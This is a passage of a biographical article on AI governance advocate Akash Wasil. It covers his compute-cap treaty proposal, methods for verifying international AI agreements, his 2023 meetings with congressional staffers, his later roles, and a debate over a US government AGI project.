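Both domestic proposals leave the problem of other countries unsolved. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) drafted an agreement to address it. The agreement would limit training runs by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or individual arithmetic steps, that the chips carry out. Only a single international project could train models above a "moratorium threshold" of 10^24 FLOP. Developers would need a regulator's approval for training between that and a lower "danger threshold", below which training would continue as before. Countries would also test emergency plans, protect whistleblowers and promise not to enter an arms race.

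*Taking control* calls the international project MAGIC, the Multinational AGI Consortium. MAGIC would be the only place in the world where people worked on the most powerful AI, and it would have closed facilities and no commercial rivals. It would also set the thresholds, and developers in the middle band would have to present affirmative evidence of safety. The treaty would therefore make the burden of proof that Wasil advocates part of international law.

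Miotti and Wasil deliberately set the cap low, at 10^24 FLOP, which they estimated was about the size of ChatGPT. By 2024 the largest models had used about ten times as much, so under the cap companies could not have legally trained models that large again. Miotti and Wasil defended the figure by arguing that experts expected AGI within a few years and that better algorithms keep making a given amount of compute more powerful.

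That second reason is also the main difficulty with any fixed cap. If better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, then after three years a run at the cap would achieve what once took 8 × 10^24 FLOP. MAGIC would have to cut the cap to an eighth of its original level to keep the same limit on ability. Each cut would bring more developers under the ban and make cheating cheaper. Miotti and Wasil said that MAGIC would have to keep updating the thresholds, though they twice mistakenly wrote that a threshold set too low, rather than too high, could let someone build AGI outside the project.

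Giving one institution a monopoly on the most powerful AI could create an unprecedented concentration of power, which *Affirmative safety* later listed among the risks that regulators should limit. Miotti and Wasil relied on democratic oversight by the member countries to prevent it, but said little about how this oversight would work if the members disagreed.

They hoped that one major country would adopt a national cap and that most of the major AI powers would sign the treaty within a year of the November 2023 summit. This did not happen, but researchers have kept working on the idea. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites the draft alongside treaty proposals from 2025.

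### Catching violations

Countries are unlikely to give up powerful AI if they can't tell whether their rivals have done the same. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), which Wasil wrote with Tom Reed, Jack William Miller and Peter Barnett, examines ten ways to find secret data centres and forbidden training runs. Some work without the suspected country's help, some need its permission, and some depend on changes to AI chips.

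Energy monitoring belongs to the first group. Training uses a lot of electricity, so someone who knows how much power reaches a site can estimate how much computing goes on there. The paper warns that such estimates may catch only large violations, and a rough calculation suggests that the 2023 cap would be too low to enforce this way. A leading AI chip of 2023 performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and draws about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling. A thousand of these would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 29 days while drawing 1.4 megawatts, about as much as a thousand American homes. A country could hide that in any industrial district, and could hide a much larger data centre inside a power plant.

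Data centre inspections give more detail. Inspectors would compare the chips' serial numbers with a declared inventory, look for signs of tampering and read logs of the chips' activity. New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed 18 inspections a year, which also relied on counting specific hardware. A country could move undeclared chips out before the inspectors arrived, falsify the logs or refuse entry, though a refusal would itself be informative. The logs would require chips that record their activity in a form that is hard to alter, so inspections work best alongside new hardware rules.

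Under chip-based reporting, low-level software on each chip would raise an alarm if, for example, someone connected more chips than the agreement allowed. The paper's closest precedent is a line of Nvidia graphics cards that could detect and restrict mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. But miners had got round the restriction on most of those cards by 2022, and a government would have far more resources than they did. A cheat could also spread a training run over many small groups of chips, or use the large stock of older chips that have no such software.

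To address these weaknesses, the paper proposes combining methods so that one covers the gaps in another. If three methods each had a 50% chance of catching a violation and failed independently, together they would catch it 87.5% of the time. The real figure would be lower, though nobody has measured it, because the methods would often fail together. For example, a data centre under a power plant is hidden from both satellites and energy monitoring, and domestically made chips appear in neither customs records nor purchases from foreign suppliers.

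Scher and Thiergart later concluded in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that many of the best technical solutions don't exist yet, but that physical access to data centres can often take their place. If so, countries could start with inspectors instead of waiting for a new generation of chips. Such inspections are intrusive, however, and *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies of earlier security agreements, notes that how much inspection countries will accept depends on how dangerous they think the technology is.

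Wasil and colleagues had asked for future work in which one side invents ways to cheat and the other tries to detect them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) took up part of this proposal. It looked for ways to defeat each candidate method, scored the methods for effectiveness, false alarms, secrecy, security, speed and cost, and grouped the better ones into six layers. Its findings were also checked with 18 experts. This analysis is more systematic than that of the 2024 paper, which gave a single example of evasion for most methods, but it did not test the methods in practice.

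Wasil and colleagues left it to others to decide what should happen to a country caught breaking the treaty, though they remarked that smuggling a few chips should bring a milder response than an illegal training run. They also covered only the training of models. A country that already had a dangerous model, whether trained before the treaty or stolen, could go on using it without being detected by any of the ten methods.

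## Work with Congress, affiliations and current role

Before he wrote most of these proposals, Wasil tried out the basic ideas on US congressional staffers. He reports having about 50 to 70 meetings with them about AI risk in May and June 2023. The account comes from *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a December 2023 LessWrong dialogue in which a user named hath interviewed Wasil, who appears as Orpheus.

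### How the meetings came about

Wasil started working on AI governance at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, in March 2023. One of his projects was to help CAIS respond to a request for comments on AI accountability from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department. While outlining a proposal for a government body to oversee frontier AI, he began to wonder what policymakers would think of the idea.

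Wasil asked 10 to 20 people in AI governance for advice. The vast majority had never spoken to a congressional staffer. Many thought such work was important and neglected, and several urged him to try it, but one fairly prominent person explicitly told him not to. CAIS approved the trip, but it was Wasil's idea. His political experience was limited to writing for the *Harvard Political Review* and taking part in Harvard's Institute of Politics as a student. He prepared by reading books about Congress and rehearsing with policymakers he knew, asking them for blunt criticism.

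He got the meetings by sending a short mass email to staffers who handled technology policy. In it, he said he was at CAIS, described the organisation in a bullet point or two and mentioned the response to the Commerce Department. He planned to hold a few meetings and book more only if those went well. So many staffers replied that he doubted he could have done the same on any other subject.

Most of the people he met were legislative assistants or legislative correspondents, who rank below an office's chief of staff and legislative director. He offered to answer questions about AI, but staffers usually wanted him to speak first. He then introduced CAIS, said he worked on global security risks from advanced AI, and outlined a few ideas for regulation, including a licensing regime.

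From the end of May he could also cite a one-sentence statement from CAIS that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included the heads of major AI companies and a member of the House, Ted Lieu. Wasil had helped draft it before going to Washington, but had doubted that another open letter would achieve much. By December he thought his contribution to the statement had mattered over 100 times more than many other things he did.

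### How staffers responded

Wasil had expected people to dismiss extinction as science fiction, but most had no firm view, and some said they were already worried. They were busy, knew little about AI and were grateful to anyone who would explain what a large language model is or how many companies build the most advanced ones. They also asked about deepfakes and how to regulate AI without stifling innovation or losing to China.

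Few of them planned to do anything about it. Many were glad that somebody else was working on the problem and did not expect their member of Congress to take it up. In about 10% of offices, the member was very interested and was considering legislation. About two staffers introduced Wasil to the member they worked for, and others sent him drafts or referred him to colleagues. He counted about four people who both cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to move a bill forward, or 6% to 8% of his meetings. He thought most of the trip's value came from finding these allies.

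That is a more useful measure than how friendly the meetings were, because staffers are supposed to be kind to visitors, as Wasil pointed out, and would not have told him he had wasted their time. The dialogue does not connect any bill or amendment to the meetings. He also thought that Congress passes few bills of any kind because a bill can fail at so many stages.

One commenter on *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* complained that Wasil had left out committees, whose chairs hold much of the power in Congress, and said that the members who matter least are the easiest to reach. Wasil agreed that committees are extremely important, especially for anyone pushing a specific bill. Another commenter, who had tried AI policy work in Washington in 2018, thought that lobbyists and other outsiders write most legislation and that many staffers are hired for their skill at seeming to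 listen. They still considered Wasil's handful of allies a real achievement.

### What Wasil would change

Staffers often asked to see draft legislation, and Wasil had none. Next time he would bring some, because people who brought a bill seemed to be taken more seriously. He would also bring business cards and a one-page summary, which he only started using halfway through the trip. The response to the Commerce Department was more than 20 pages long, and he wished it had been much shorter.

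That same spring, Wasil argued against Richard Ngo that campaigners could begin with loose ideas. The meetings partly support Wasil's view, since staffers were happy to talk to someone who had little more than loose ideas. But the offices most likely to act wanted something they could edit, which was closer to what Ngo had said was missing.

He also regretted mentioning loss of control, superintelligence and AI systems that improve themselves only as items in a longer list of dangers. He would now give them more prominence.

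About a year later, Wasil reviewed the dialogue for LessWrong's annual selection of its best posts. He wrote that officials no longer needed to hear that AI matters for national security. They now needed clear explanations of specific dangers, above all misalignment (AI with unintended goals), and requests that a particular agency could act on. The usual American approach to a dangerous new technology is to develop it before any adversary does. Wasil wanted more people to explain why this would fail for AI, since developing it first does not remove any danger that comes from the technology itself.

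The review advised people to argue from American interests, because US officials will judge an international agreement mainly by what it does for the United States. It also warned against assuming that each party has one view. Ronald Reagan, for example, championed arms control talks despite the Republican Party's hawkish reputation.

### Speaking plainly, and the risk of doing it badly

Wasil wanted more "high-directness advocacy", his term for telling policymakers what one actually believes rather than what they are likely to welcome. His intended audience was people he later called reasonable newcomers, such as a national security expert who has just been told to find out what is going on with advanced AI. Such a person has not followed years of argument among specialists, and rebuttals of views they have never heard do little to help them. They need to know what the speaker believes,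 why, and what should follow from it.

His meetings give this some support, because most of the staffers who heard about extinction did not laugh. The meetings are weaker evidence about the most alarming claims, because he deliberately played those down.

The case against sending more people like Wasil to Congress is that a newcomer who sounds alarmist or bluffs about the facts may leave an office less willing to hear from anyone on the subject. The commenter who had gone to Washington in 2018 admitted to having been one of the "socially-inept" people who cause this problem, and advised others to visit and let people there judge them before moving. Because staffers are polite, as Wasil himself noted, someone who does this harm will probably never find out.

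Wasil acknowledged the risk but thought people in AI policy gave it too much weight. Doing nothing also has drawbacks, and in 2023 Congress had not yet made up its mind about AI. He wanted experienced people to give newcomers tips, describe specific mistakes and explain exactly how things could go wrong. Instead, he often met a general wariness of new efforts, which he said made it harder to think clearly or speak directly. He granted that some people in Washington would lose influence if they said everything they believed, and that newcomers should practise in lower-stakes meetings.

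He got a lot of advice before he went, so his trip is little evidence of how untrained people would do. A second reviewer of the dialogue asked to hear from people who had used it as a guide. Their accounts would be a better test of whether others can repeat what he did.

### Affiliations from 2023 to 2025

While at CAIS, Wasil also co-wrote early issues of its *AI Safety Newsletter*. By autumn 2023 he was at Control AI, working on the compute cap treaty. The notes to a podcast interview by littieramblings also list the Center for AI Policy among his employers, without dates. That organisation took the approach the staffers had asked for. Jason Green-Lowe and Jakub Kraus, who worked there, had met more than 50 congressional staffers and were drafting a model bill when they gave the interview *Talking With People Who Speak to Congressional Staffers about AI risk*.

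In the summer of 2024 Wasil supervised research fellows in the ERA AI Fellowship in Cambridge, England. Writing as Orpheus, he said he had talked to about six of them in the first week or so, and he posted the advice he kept repeating. Around this time, an author's note in Georgetown Security Studies Review described him as an incoming student in Georgetown University's Security Studies Program in Washington. Neither of his later professional profiles mentions Georgetown, so it is unclear whether he completed the degree.

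By then, Wasil was also urging others to move towards government. After several people left OpenAI, he suggested in *Akash's Shortform*, a series of short LessWrong posts, that everyone on an AI company's governance team, and many of its technical researchers, should spend at least two hours considering other jobs. He thought competition left such teams little room to change what their companies did, whereas governments were still unsure what to do. One reader worried that the companies would end up with almost nobody who took safety seriously. Wasil agreed that this would be a problem if a large share left, but he expected higher pay and faster-moving work to keep more than enough safety-minded people at the companies.

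In 2025, Wasil joined the majority staff of the House Select Committee on strategic competition with the Chinese Communist Party as a TechCongress fellow. He worked on AI, semiconductors and export controls, which limit what technology American companies can sell abroad. In April of that year, the committee published a report on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that called for tighter controls on chips. It is not known whether Wasil contributed to the report.

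His TechCongress profile presents the move as a natural next step. It lists earlier projects on competition with China, chip export controls, and the security and energy needs of data centres. According to the profile, he had also helped research groups contribute to initiatives at the Departments of Commerce and Homeland Security, and had most recently worked with a Californian research group to organise briefings on how AI affects cybersecurity. The profile describes this kind of work as "tech translation", meaning keeping policymakers up to date on technical findings. In the 2023 dialogue, Wasil had put fellows at the bottom of a congressional office's usual hierarchy, but said that a fellow can have a lot of influence on a subject if the member trusts them on it.

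### A Manhattan Project for AGI

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's first recommendation to Congress was a government programme to build AGI. *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered*, a commentary published that week, compared the idea to the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. Late that year, Wasil asked LessWrong readers whether such a project would be better than the existing race between companies. He asked them to assume that the project would begin as an attempt to beat China but that its aims might change.

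Wasil's impression was that it would. If a leading company discovered that its systems were dangerously misaligned, it could do little to end the race except go to the government. A national project would already be part of the government, with access to the president, the Defense Department and the National Security Council, so it could more easily slow down or seek an international agreement. He also expected a national project to have stricter security, which mattered because the United States might feel unable to pause if China had stolen a model only one generation behind the American one. He thought national security officials were also less inclined than technology companies to put speed ahead of caution.

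Akash cautioned that he had not thought about the question much and could well be wrong, and that a project that improved on the status quo was not necessarily the best thing to campaign for. In another post in the series, he had ranked a race between companies as the most dangerous way to develop superintelligence, an American project with a lead of one to three years as safer, and an international project with a lead of ten years or more as safest. He wanted people to advocate for the international project until there was enough evidence that it could not be done, which fits the treaty he had helped draft in 2023.

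Ngo thought a national project would make things worse, because people might start one later with better motives. Wasil replied that a company could build AGI before the political mood changed, and that every year of delay would leave a more powerful model exposed to theft. Another commenter sided with Ngo, arguing that new information is far more likely to redirect a project that does not exist yet than one already under way. Much would depend on whether the project's leaders were willing to question its main goal, and those chosen to beat China might not be willing.

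Oliver Habryka doubted that the government would build a centralised project. He expected it to subsidise industry instead, which would create momentum to keep going when the work became dangerous, in secret if necessary. This is the strongest objection to Wasil's argument, because nearly every advantage Wasil listed depends on the government being in control. Companies that received public money without government control would race faster. Wasil seemed to recognise the problem, and asked what the government should demand in return for subsidies. One suggestion was full visibility into the companies' work and a rule that they sell their most powerful models only to the government.

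The commenter davekasten questioned the assumption that security officials are cautious. Some have managed nuclear deterrence carefully for decades, he wrote, while others ran the Iran-Contra affair, in which Reagan administration officials secretly sold arms to Iran. He could not tell which kind would run the project, and Wasil put the question back to him without offering an answer. Others worried that announcing the project would provoke China into racing, or that secrecy would cut outside safety researchers off from the newest methods. An article in Lawfare raises a related objection, that secretive, centralised development of AGI would concentrate power and make the public lose trust in AI, as it did in nuclear energy because of the association with weapons.

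Some readers agreed with Wasil. One argued that the first AI systems able to transform economies and armies will cause extreme tension between states, no matter who builds them, and that only governments can make the decisions needed to defuse it. That is a good reason for governments to be closely involved before such systems exist, though they could do this through regulation and treaties without building the systems.

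### Current role

Wasil's last publicly stated position is senior research associate at the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank in Waterloo, Ontario. His contributor profile at Lawfare lists this position and describes his work as being on AI and national security. The profile is undated but was online in June 2026.

The Lawfare page that gives his CIGI post may be older than his TechCongress fellowship. It does not mention TechCongress or the House committee, and his TechCongress profile already lists Lawfare among the outlets that had published or featured his work. If Lawfare has not updated the page since then, he may have held the CIGI post before he went to Congress. He does not appear to have stayed on in Congress as of December 2025, since TechCongress's list that month of fellows who had become congressional staff does not include him. It is unclear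 when he joined CIGI or whether he still works there.

Wasil was still commenting on AI policy in 2026. When Anthropic published a post saying it would research how developers could verify a slowdown or pause in frontier AI, he called the post probably the best statement on AI risk from any frontier company in recent memory.
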